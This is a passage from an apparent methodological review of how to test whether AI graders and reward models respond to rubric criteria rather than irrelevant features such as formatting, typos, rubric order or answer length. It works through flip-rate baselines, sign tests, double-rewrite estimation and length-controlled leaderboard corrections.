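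Researchers tested how well seven fairly small models could judge whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. A relevant edit might change "may improve performance in this basin" to cover all basins, or delete the word "may". An irrelevant edit changed the formatting, the register or the order of clauses. Each model gave a graded score, and the researchers chose its cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same after at least 90% of the irrelevant edits.

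On average, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed after only 31.9% of relevant ones. Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict after 97.9% of irrelevant edits, which tied for the highest rate, but changed it after just 9.3% of relevant ones. A test that used only irrelevant edits would have ranked it joint best. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict after 56.1% of relevant edits, the highest rate of any model tested.

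The models responded to content, changing their verdicts almost six times as often after relevant edits as after irrelevant ones. Many of the edits were also only a word or two long, and a strict cut-off for stability reduces sensitivity somewhat. The results varied a lot with the kind of edit. Strengthening a quantifier, such as from "some" to "all", changed 44.5% of verdicts, and removing a hedge changed 21%. A grader can therefore respond well to one criterion and poorly to another, so the second arm should cover each criterion in the rubric. For essays, the tester should also check the direction of the change, because a higher mark after the tester inserts an error is not evidence of careful reading.

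*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free toolkit for both arms from the research organisation RAND. The toolkit inverts the content of an answer, changes its layout, paraphrases it, lengthens or shortens it, and submits identical copies to measure stability. A person can accept, correct or reject each edit. The paper's trials mostly used ten items per test, which is too few to rank graders. A grader that gets eight of ten right could have a true success rate from about 44% to 97%.

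A tester can also keep the answer fixed and reverse the criterion, as *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) does.

### A worked example

Suppose a grader passes or fails each of 200 essays. The tester has it grade the same essays again, and then grade reformatted versions. For simplicity, assume that when the grader regrades the unchanged essays, as many verdicts change from pass to fail as from fail to pass.

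| Second grading | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | All flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical essays | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6% |
| Reformatted essays | 26 | 4 | 30 | 15% |

The net shift is (26 − 4) / 200 = 11 percentage points, which is how much reformatting raised the pass rate. The excess flip rate is (30 − 12) / 200 = 9 percentage points. The net shift is larger because reformatting added 20 upward flips and removed two downward ones, so the difference between upward and downward flips grew by 22 while the total grew by only 18.

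An exact sign test shows whether chance could explain the direction. If reformatting had no effect, the reformatted essay would be just another repeat, and each flip would be as likely to go up as down. The test therefore calculates how often 30 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 4. Of the 2³⁰ possible sequences, 31,931 contain four tails or fewer, a probability of about 0.00003. Doubling this to include splits in the other direction gives 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000, so chance is a poor explanation. The size of the effect is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval for the net shift of roughly 6 to 16 points.

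The sign test would miss a feature that raised some essays' scores and lowered others. If the 30 flips had split 15 to 15, the net shift would be zero, but the excess flip rate would still be 9 points. The test also fails if the tester selects essays by their first result. A tester who reformats only failed essays will see every flip go upward, because a failed essay can only flip to a pass.

The sign test also assumes that the essays are independent. Ryu and colleagues built 3,822 test items from only 42 questions by inserting different pairs of names, so a few odd questions could have produced hundreds of similar flips. They therefore counted flips within each question and ran the sign test on the 42 questions. Similarly, a tester whose 200 verdicts cover 20 students and 10 criteria should count flips within each student and run the test on the 20 students.

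The tester still has to judge whether 11 points is too much for an optional feature, and can compare it with the effect in the second arm. If deleting all the evidence lowered the pass rate by 60 points, a reasonable examiner might accept an 11-point effect for headings. If deleting the evidence lowered it by only 12, headings would affect the grade almost as much as a required criterion, which is much harder to defend.

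### When a shift changes results

Whether an error is legally material depends on how likely it is to have changed the outcome, which a tester can measure for a grader. If a feature adds d marks to every script, it changes a fail to a pass for each script that would be short of the pass mark by d marks or less without the feature. The same shift can therefore change many results or almost none, depending on how many scripts are in that range.

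The Belgian geometry exam had a pass mark of 20 out of 40, and Gemini's marks for the 435 scripts had a mean of 15.1 and a standard deviation of 8.5. If those marks followed a bell curve, an irrelevant feature that added one mark would turn about 18 fails into passes, because that many scripts would be within one mark of passing. With a pass mark of 35, the same feature would change one or two results.

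A shift on a single criterion has a smaller effect on the final result. Suppose reformatting raises the pass rate on one two-mark criterion by 11 percentage points. About 37 scripts would be within two marks below the pass mark, and if the shift affected them like any others, about four would pass because of it.

Chance also affects these borderline scripts. The 23 scripts that got mixed results across Schaus and Ronval's four runs averaged 19.88 marks. A school worried about wrong results for such scripts should therefore check for random variation between runs as well as bias.

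These figures describe a whole group, but a student who challenges a mark wants to know about one script. The tester can grade that script 50 times with headings and 50 times without. If it fails all 50 times without headings and passes 46 times with them, the headings clearly matter under either legal rule. If it passes only four times with them, an English court would probably find it highly likely that the outcome would have been the same, while an Australian court might still see a realistic chance of a different one. Neither rule sets a percentage, so the tester has to choose one in advance.

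### Edits that change more than intended

The hardest part of the test is changing only one feature. Chen and colleagues had three people label all 478 of their edited sentences without knowing which sentence in a pair was the edit. The edits to formatting, register and word order met the agreement threshold the researchers had set, but the two kinds of edit that added length did not, so the researchers dropped both.

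Part of the problem was that the model writing the edits padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add claims that were not in the evidence. In the first batch of 46, about two-thirds of the padded sentences made a different claim from the original, according to most annotators. Rewriting the instructions three times did not help. An automatic filter for such phrases reduced the share to about one in nine, but the annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes the claim. A grader that rewards such padded text may be responding to the added claims.

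Edits that leave the prose untouched are much easier to check than edits that reword it. Five of the seven kinds of edit in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) only added notes or citation markers. Six graduate students checked the two kinds that reworded the answer by comparing 500 pairs for factual consistency, logic and overall quality.

Models can do some of this checking, but imperfectly. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two models checked 529 edits that people had also labelled. Of the edits that both models accepted, 94% were correct by the human labels, compared with 83% of all the edits. But the models rejected half of the correct edits, partly for faults that the human labels did not cover. When the models checked the accepted edits again in a new order, they accepted only 86% to 94% of them.

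Reber and colleagues offer a statistical remedy. They studied reward models, which are AI graders that output a single number and that developers use to train other models. They noticed that GPT-4o, which they used to rewrite texts, almost always corrected typos whatever they had asked it to change. To see how much this matters, they tested a feature that should have no effect, which was whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of those reviews scored as follows:

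| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs two points, when the typos are the real cause. The remedy is to rewrite the text twice, first removing the feature and then restoring it, and to compare the two rewritten versions. Neither has typos, so the difference is zero, which is the right answer. For a text that starts with the feature, the estimate is

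effect = score(rewrite of the rewrite) − score(rewrite).

As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The proof that this works needs two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and the grader's response to them must simply add to its response to the feature. Fixing typos satisfies the first assumption, because GPT-4o does it in both directions. Changes in length are less likely to satisfy it, since a model may invent claims when it lengthens an essay and drop claims when it shortens one. The second assumption would fail if headings helped only messy essays, because the rewrites are all tidy. Someone also has to read the rewrites to check that they changed the right feature, since no formula can show this.

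### Noise that looks like bias

Ryu and colleagues found that random typos don't produce random errors that cancel out over many texts. They studied models that read a passage about two people and decide whether it supports a stereotype-related claim about the first person, the second or neither. They then added typos to about 30% of the words and had the models judge the passages again.

| Model | Neutral to taking a side | Taking a side to neutral |
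|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Llama had called 55% of the clean passages neutral, so there were about as many chances for a label to change from neutral to supporting a side as the reverse. The typos made it label passages as supporting a side when it had previously called them neutral. Someone who used it to compare carefully edited articles with hastily typed posts would find more bias in the posts even if both expressed the same views.

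Ryu and colleagues suggest that a model must take in the whole passage to call it neutral, but can take a side based on one surviving fragment. The results fit this explanation, though the researchers did not test it directly. They also did not have people confirm that the corrupted passages kept their meaning, although their rules never added or removed content words. The effect also depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.4's 30 to 24 split is compatible with chance, and they report no repeat baseline for it, so some of its flips may be unrelated to typos.

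If essay grades flip mostly in one direction after an edit, the edit had an effect, but the flips don't show which part of it was responsible. If the edit added both headings and stray formatting symbols, the tester needs a third version with only the symbols added.

### Unstable single verdicts

Many published tests grade each item once. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that pair. The rate ranged from zero on about three in ten pairs to more than 20% on a similar share.

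Yagubyan also calls this figure a flip rate, but it is lower than the rate at which two gradings disagree. If a grader gives its less common verdict 20% of the time, two independent gradings differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. A tester who used 20% as the baseline would mistake ordinary noise for an effect.

The 13.6% is probably high for most uses. Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality and shuffled their order between repeats, so order may have caused some of the changes. With these pairs, a majority vote needed 11 repeats on average to match the 50-repeat verdict 95% of the time.

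Grading the same essay repeatedly matters most when the question is about that one essay. To estimate an average effect on a fixed grading budget, a tester usually does better to add essays, because repeats don't reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between essays.

The baseline also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In an audit of essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the model, to the researchers' choice of temperature. Setting it to zero reduces the variation but does not always remove it. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) explains that companies process many requests together and may route them through different parts of a model, which can change the output. A tester should therefore measure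 the baseline at the settings the grader will use.

Averaging the scores from many repeats reduces random error but not bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that the most repeatable of the models it tested for repeatability was also one of the most strongly influenced by which answer came first.

Using several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, studied panels of 5 to 17 models on five benchmarks and found that the majority vote was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. They propose a way to estimate which verdicts are risky without knowing the right answers. It splits the log-odds of each verdict into several parts:

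log-odds = (model's responsiveness × panel's preference on the item) + model's general lean + shared effect of the edit + model's own extra response to the edit + noise.

The shared effect corresponds to the average effect defined earlier, measured in log-odds. A verdict counts as riskier if the panel is uncertain, if individual models disagree with the rest, or if edits such as swapping the answers change the probabilities. Among the half of the items that the method rated safest, the error rate fell to between 6% and 24%. Errors remain partly because the method can't distinguish a correct verdict from a mistake that every model makes confidently in every version of the test.

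### Correlation mistaken for reliance

A simpler study would skip the editing and compare the average marks of essays with and without headings. Suppose essays with headings average 68 and the others average 61. The seven-point gap may exist because better students use more headings. If the tester adds headings to the second group and its average rises to 62, the headings were worth one point and the other six came from something else.

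Reber and colleagues compared both methods on several leading reward models. The simple comparison gave much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment, so it can exaggerate a grader's reliance on a feature or hide it. For the same reason, the near-zero correlation between length and verdict that Norman and colleagues report does not show that length has no effect.

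Agreement with human graders has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues trained a simple predictor on surface features alone, such as length, punctuation and formatting. The predictor matched 67.4% of the votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The 21 models that Norman and colleagues tested matched 79% to 85% of the votes on the same benchmark, so a grader could reach much of that agreement without understanding the answers.

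## Do AI graders apply the criteria they are given?

An AI grader ignores a required consideration when one of its criteria has no effect on the score, for example when an essay with invented evidence scores as well as one with real evidence. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this when they made very small edits, and other researchers have tested for it by reversing whole answers and whole criteria. Another method compares a grader's overall verdict with its own scores on the separate criteria, which requires no edits.

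### Schematic adherence

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, made this comparison and called the result schematic adherence. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult requests on which a grader compares each model's answer with a fixed baseline answer. For each comparison, the grader scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. It gave all six scores in one response, each on a five-level scale.

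A regression finds the weights that best predict the overall verdict from the criterion scores:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε.

Here o is the overall verdict, f₁ to f₅ are the criterion scores, the βs are the fitted weights, and ε is whatever the criterion scores fail to predict. A second regression adds the square of each score and the product of each pair, which lets one criterion change how much another counts. The quality of either fit is

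R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²,

where ô is the predicted verdict and ō the average verdict. R² is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average every time. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two values.

| Grader | Unexplained variance | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% | 0.48 |
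| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% | 0.10–0.13 |

These graders date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score differently. An R² of 0.10 suggests that the verdict had little to do with the rubric. A later paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), treats the shortfall as a bias of size √(1 − R²). By that formula, GPT-4o-mini's bias is 0.51 and DeepSeek's worst figure is 0.95.

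### What the unexplained part can and cannot prove

A grader can follow its criteria faithfully and still have a low R², so the shortfall is not necessarily all bias. The graders were instructed to consider how much each criterion mattered for the kind of request. Safety, for example, might matter a lot in a medical question and hardly at all in a coding one. The law generally leaves such weighing to the decision-maker, but the regression fits one set of weights to all 500 requests.

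Suppose correctness alone decides half of a grader's verdicts and style alone decides the other half. If the two scores are independent and have equal variance, R² is 0.5, so half of the variance looks unexplained even though the criteria determined every verdict.

This defence works only if the criteria vary separately. If the two scores in the same example have a correlation of ρ, R² becomes (1 + ρ)/2. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. At 0.93, the formula gives an R² of about 0.97. If the scores on individual answers were that closely correlated, changing weights could account for only a few percentage points of unexplained variance.

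Noise could account for more of the unexplained variation. The researchers recorded a tie whenever their software could not find a verdict in the grader's response, and those ties have nothing to do with the criteria. A tester could measure the noise by grading everything twice. Any unexplained variation that recurs in both runs reflects a consistent influence outside the five scores, but the regression cannot identify that influence. It might be headings, or something the rubric permits, such as originality.

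A grader can also show high adherence without applying the criteria. If an answer's headings lead it to raise all five criterion scores and the overall verdict together, R² would be close to 1 even though the headings caused the increase. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and it would produce correlations like the ones the researchers found. Real differences in quality would too, since stronger models tend to write answers that are better in several respects. A criterion score therefore resembles an official's written reasons, which may mention a required matter that played no part in the decision.

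### Reversing the answer or the criterion

Bagaria and colleagues tested graders more directly in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote separate criteria. For each of 500 conversations, they picked one criterion and had a model write two replies, one that met it and one that violated it. A grader then marked each reply as meeting the criterion or not.

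| Verdicts on the two replies | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the good reply meets the criterion | 186 | 37.7% |
| Only the bad reply meets it | 88 | 17.8% |
| Both meet it | 107 | 21.7% |
| Neither meets it | 112 | 22.7% |

The grader got both replies right in 37.7% of the 493 valid pairs, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each reply. It passed 59% of the replies written to meet the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it, so it responded only weakly to the content.

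The grader was Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and is very small by current standards. Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote the replies. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, but some of the 88 backwards verdicts may still come from replies in which Mistral did not follow its instructions. The published settings also give a temperature of 1.0 for every query, which makes verdicts fairly random, and there is no baseline for how often the verdict changes when the same query is repeated. The experiment shows that a grader can fail this test badly, but it is weak evidence of how often better graders fail it.

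In their second experiment, the researchers kept the reply the same and had Mistral reverse the criterion. The verdict flipped as expected in 16.8% of pairs when a Gemma model had written the reply and in 32.2% when a Llama model had. These figures look even worse, but they are harder to interpret because a reply can fail both a criterion and its reverse. For example, a reply that never mentions doctors meets neither "advises the patient to see a doctor today" nor "advises the patient not to see a doctor today", so a careful grader would give the same verdict twice.

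In most of the supposed failures, the grader marked both the criterion and its reverse as not met. This happened in 82.4% of the Gemma pairs and 64.7% of the Llama pairs. The grader marked both as met, which is much harder to defend, in only 0.8% and 3.1%. The low flip rates can't be read as error rates unless someone checks which replies met neither version.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the grader's verdicts from the text of each criterion, without seeing the replies. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, where 50% is chance. This could mean that the grader reacts to the wording of criteria, or that some criteria are harder to meet than others, just as a teacher can often guess which exam questions most students will get wrong. The researchers acknowledge the second explanation and ran the reversals to rule it out, but the reversals have the problems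 just described.

### Negated and irrelevant sentences

In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu gradually damaged answers by negating sentences, deleting them or adding irrelevant ones, and tracked how the scores changed on HealthBench and on WildBench, a set of real user requests. Negation lowered scores sharply, so the graders evidently responded to what the sentences meant. The slopes were about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If both the score and the share of negated sentences run from 0 to 1, negating another tenth of an answer lowers the score by about 4 points out of 100 on HealthBench and 5.5 on WildBench.

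Irrelevant sentences had much less effect. Lowering the score by a quarter often took changes to more than 35% of the sentences. Sharma and colleagues count this as a weakness, but under the legal test, whether it is one depends on the rubric. An answer that names the right drug and dose meets the criteria that require them, however much irrelevant text surrounds them. To deduct marks for that text, a grader would need a criterion such as conciseness.

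The rubric may also be at fault when a grader misses something serious. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes tests in which models inserted false claims into medical answers. On HealthBench, where questions had between 2 and 31 criteria, the original and corrupted answers received the same score more often when there were fewer criteria. If no criterion covers a false claim, the score may not change even if the grader applies every criterion correctly. More criteria did not fully solve the problem, because when the scores differed, the original scored higher less often on questions with many criteria.

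### Changing what the rubric requires

Newer graders do much better when the criteria are concrete. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude 5.5 models grade security reports on imaginary computer systems. Of these reports, 24 were correct and 48 each had one planted flaw, such as a missing or invented finding. The grader answered a list of yes-or-no checks and passed a report only if every answer was yes.

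With no checks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that had left out a finding. With two handwritten checks it caught 52.1% of all flawed reports, with four 74.0%, and with six 100%. It passed 95.8% of the correct reports each time. Adding a criterion therefore made the grader catch flaws it would otherwise have missed, which is what the first limb of the legal test requires.

The models applied bad criteria just as consistently. When Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the checks, it included demands that were not part of the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Three Claude graders passed between 0% and 4.2% of the correct reports using these checks, compared with at least 95.8% using the handwritten ones. The graders disagreed widely only when the criteria were vague. When asked to rate reports on a general scale from 1 to 5, with 5 needed to pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the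 correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

This is good evidence that current graders can apply explicit criteria, but the conditions were favourable because the handwritten checks matched the planted flaws and the grader could verify each one against an inventory of the system. A grader has no comparable way to verify a criterion such as "argues persuasively".

Changing the criteria made much less difference in Yorke's *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), where GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. Yorke replaced the usual criteria, which included helpfulness, concision and creativity, with criteria that put accuracy first. The outcome changed on 26.9% of prompts. But rerunning the comparison with the same criteria also changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts with the old criteria and 19.3% with the new ones. Replacing the criteria therefore changed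 only 6.7 percentage points more outcomes than rerunning did on average.

GPT-4.1 may have mostly ignored its instructions, or the two sets of criteria may usually favour the same answer, since a wrong solution to a mathematics problem isn't very helpful. To tell these explanations apart, a tester needs pairs in which the more accurate answer is clearly less helpful.

### Exam questions with official answers

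The best results come from *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), which used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams in eight subjects. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered the questions, each at three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it responds. The same six configurations then graded all the answers, along with an empty answer sheet and a sheet of official answers. Each configuration graded the eight 24-question sheets three times, for a total of 3,456 verdicts.

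The graders gave the empty sheet zero every time and gave the official answers an average of 99% of full marks. More effort in writing raised Luna's average from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks, while more effort in grading changed the average mark by at most 0.006. Stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, gave almost the same marks as the cheap ones.

Lin divided the variance of the scores into three parts. The answer accounted for 95.6%, the choice of grader for 0.2%, and the remaining 4.3% came from particular graders treating particular answers differently. A related measure, the intraclass correlation, expresses reliability as a single number:

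reliability = V(answer) / [V(answer) + V(grader) + V(rest)],

where V is the variance from each source. It is 1 if graders are interchangeable and 0 if the score reflects nothing about the answer. For a single round of grading it was 0.922.

These figures show that the graders were consistent, but not that they applied the criteria. If the graders had only counted words, the answers would still have accounted for 100% of the variance in scores. Lin found no sign that length or the grader's own model family raised scores, so the graders were probably not just rewarding length. The calculation also pools all 24 questions, so part of the 95.6% reflects the difference between easy and hard questions. No human marked the answers, so there are no human scores to compare with the graders' scores.

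### The criteria or the answer key?

Lin then removed parts of the rubric from 12 of the questions and had the same graders mark the same answers again. In the table below, the spread is how far apart the graders placed the six writers, taken as the median across the five questions that separated the writers well.

| What the grader received | Reliability | Change in average score | Spread between writers |
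|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 | 68% |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to reliability, but removing the official answer as well made the graders less reliable and more generous. The spread of marks did not shrink on a mathematics question and a civics question, because the graders could work out the answers. It fell to between 30% and 36% of its original size on questions that a grader could check only against the official answer. Without that answer, the graders' marks also differed more from the ones they had given earlier, though Luna's differed less when it used more effort.

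Lin concludes that the official answer accounts for nearly all of the graders' performance. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because it never gave graders the criteria without the official answer. The two may contain much of the same information. If a criterion awards two points for naming the correct river and the official answer names it, a grader can manage with either. The experiment shows that graders didn't need the criteria when they had the official answer, but they might have done nearly as well with the criteria alone.

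Three of the 12 questions asked for essays and had no official answer, so removing the criteria left the graders with only the question. The essays' scores stayed close together under every condition, even with a rubric of 26 levels. The six essays may have been equally good, or the graders may have been unable to tell them apart. Either way, the finding that criteria are unnecessary comes from questions with fairly definite answers.

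For such questions, comparing an answer with a correct key is a sensible way to apply a criterion like factual accuracy. But matching the key and applying the criteria can give different results when a good answer departs from the key, as in the Corn Laws example, where the reference answer attributes the repeal to famine. If the criteria require only a clear argument and specific evidence, a tester could submit a strong essay that attributes the repeal to pressure from manufacturers and a weak one that mentions famine. A grader that follows the criteria will score the strong essay higher, while one that matches answers to the key will score the weak one higher. Lin's questions included no such conflict, so his results are consistent with both kinds of grader.

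Consistent graders can also share an interpretation that the human markers did not hold. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive current models and a specialised classifier with human labels. On essays by English learners, the four automatic graders agreed with one another at 0.38 and with the human labels at 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human raters agreed with one another at 0.50. In all seven datasets that used graded levels, the models agreed more with one another than with people.

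The models may still have applied the criteria they were given. They used the researchers' version of each rubric, while the human raters had worked from the original instructions and perhaps from unwritten habits about what deserves a 3 or a 4. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest such habits as one explanation. A school that wants a model to mark as its teachers do would need to write down any such habits.

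### How the form of the rubric affects the score

A grader that applies its criteria should give the same verdict if its rubric is renumbered, reordered or rephrased without changing the meaning. No reasonable examiner would lower a student's mark because the rubric listed its criteria in a different order. The rubric's numbering, order and phrasing are easier to classify as irrelevant than an answer's headings or length, because they are not part of the answer.

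**Numbering direction.** Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back by subtracting them from 6. Normal and reversed scores agreed less than scores from two normal runs in 34 of 35 combinations of grader and benchmark. For Gemma-4-31B, scores on summaries matched 97.7% of the time between two normal runs and 80.8% of the time between normal and reversed runs. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%.

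Reversing the scale affected most of the graders least when they judged whether a summary was consistent with its source, which they could check, and more when they judged coherence or relevance. Vague criteria seem to leave more room for the habit of treating higher numbers as better. The experiment probably overstates the errors in ordinary use, because reversed scales are unusual and a grader that writes 5 for excellent out of habit would be correct on a normal scale.

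**Order.** *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the list of possible scores so that each score appeared equally often in each of five positions. A grader unaffected by order would choose each position 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions about equally often. The order of the criteria had a statistically significant effect on a criterion's score in 58 of 60 tests, and the largest gap between positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

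Xu and colleagues also ranked competing answers twice, once with a fixed order of scores and once with an average over ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes probably just broke ties, which are common among whole-number scores but rare among averages of ten scores.

**Wording and format.** Edits to a rubric can change what a grader prefers even when they appear to leave the criteria alone. In *When Rubrics Backfire*, such edits passed the usual validation on a benchmark but lowered accuracy by up to 27.9% on the kind of task the grader was meant for. The researchers call this preference drift. Models trained on the grader's verdicts picked up the shifted preferences.

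Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models and found that prompt design seldom affected accuracy but did affect leniency. More detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points on a task of judging answers right or wrong. Yorke found that the form of the reply mattered far more than the change in criteria. When GPT-4.1 had to give a verdict without reasoning first, and several of its other instructions were removed, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes.

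**Spillover between criteria.** A grader can mark each criterion in a separate request or mark them all at once, which is cheaper. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two methods on HealthBench. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict under both methods on 88.7% of criteria, but its verdicts matched on every criterion for only 36% of the replies. The second figure is lower because a reply could have up to ten criteria, and one different verdict is enough to break the match. Random variation explains little of the difference between the methods, since the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated the same task.

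A mark for evidence can therefore depend on whether the rubric also contains a criterion about tone. This effect tends to shrink when scores are averaged. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues found that scoring criteria one at a time changed the raw scores considerably but not the ranking of models, and Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same main conclusions whether criteria were scored separately or together. Averaging doesn't help a student who disputes the mark on a single criterion.

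## Does length raise the score?

Length is hard to classify because a longer answer may contain more evidence or only more padding. The effect of a longer answer on its score therefore has two parts:

change in score = value of the extra content + reward for length itself.

Only the second part can be a fault in the grader. Most studies measure the two parts together, and much of the disagreement about length comes from how studies try to separate them.

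### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The early evidence came from pairwise comparisons. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews studies in which GPT-4 tended to pick the longer of two comparably good answers. Reward models also learned to score longer answers higher, even when the extra text did not help.

A preference for longer answers distorted AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard on which GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. A model's win rate was the average probability that the grader preferred its answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer could easily manipulate this rate by changing the instructions given to the model. The baseline scored 50% against itself by definition, but 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.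 Under normal instructions, Claude 2.1 scored 15.7% and an older GPT-4 scored 15.8%, but Claude reached 24.4% just by writing longer answers.

Their remedy is a regression that predicts each verdict from three things: which model wrote the answer, how hard the request is for that model relative to the baseline, and how much longer its answer is than the baseline's. In simplified form,

P(model preferred) = σ(model + request + φ × tanh(d/s)).

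Here σ turns the sum into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. The difference in length is d, the standard deviation of such differences is s, and the fitted effect of length for the model being evaluated is φ. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length counts for less and less. It equals 0.76 when an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 when it is two. Setting the length term to zero and recalculating the probabilities gives the length-controlled win rate.

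Suppose the model and request terms add up to −0.4, φ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.61, and the model's predicted chance of winning is σ(−0.4 + 0.61), or 55%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.4), or 40%, so the model is favored only because its answer is longer.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for detailed ones. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The Arena is an imperfect standard, since its voters may also like long answers.

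The correction created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most answers down to a few characters and leave intact only the good ones of about the baseline's length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected rate was 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

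The regression also can't separate the two parts of the length effect. It estimates φ from answers that models happened to write, and the longer answers may also have more content. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* cites a later analysis that found longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, setting the length term to zero removes some of the credit for that information along with the bias.

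### Longer answers in a medical study

Longer answers score higher under some rubrics, even though most rubrics tell the grader what to look for, which should leave less room for a preference for length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly of whether graders favour their own answers, eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then graded all the answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a 0.59 rise in its rubric score (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.64) and a rank 1.31 places better out of eight.

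The study defines the overall score as the mean of five criteria, each marked from 0 to 5, so 0.59 is about 12% of the scale and more than 40% of the gap between the best and worst models' averages. But the table of length effects doesn't restate the scale, and elsewhere the study reports totals out of 25. On that scale, 0.59 would be a small effect.

The analysis compares answers to the same question marked by the same grader, and adjusts for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list, so the result can't arise simply because better models usually write more. It could still arise because a model writes more on the questions it knows more about. Three of the five criteria can also favor longer answers, since one is completeness and two others, source quality and verifiability, reward citations. Ansari and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the graders rewarded detail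 or verbosity. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so there were no human scores to help settle the question.

### How length and score can correlate without bias

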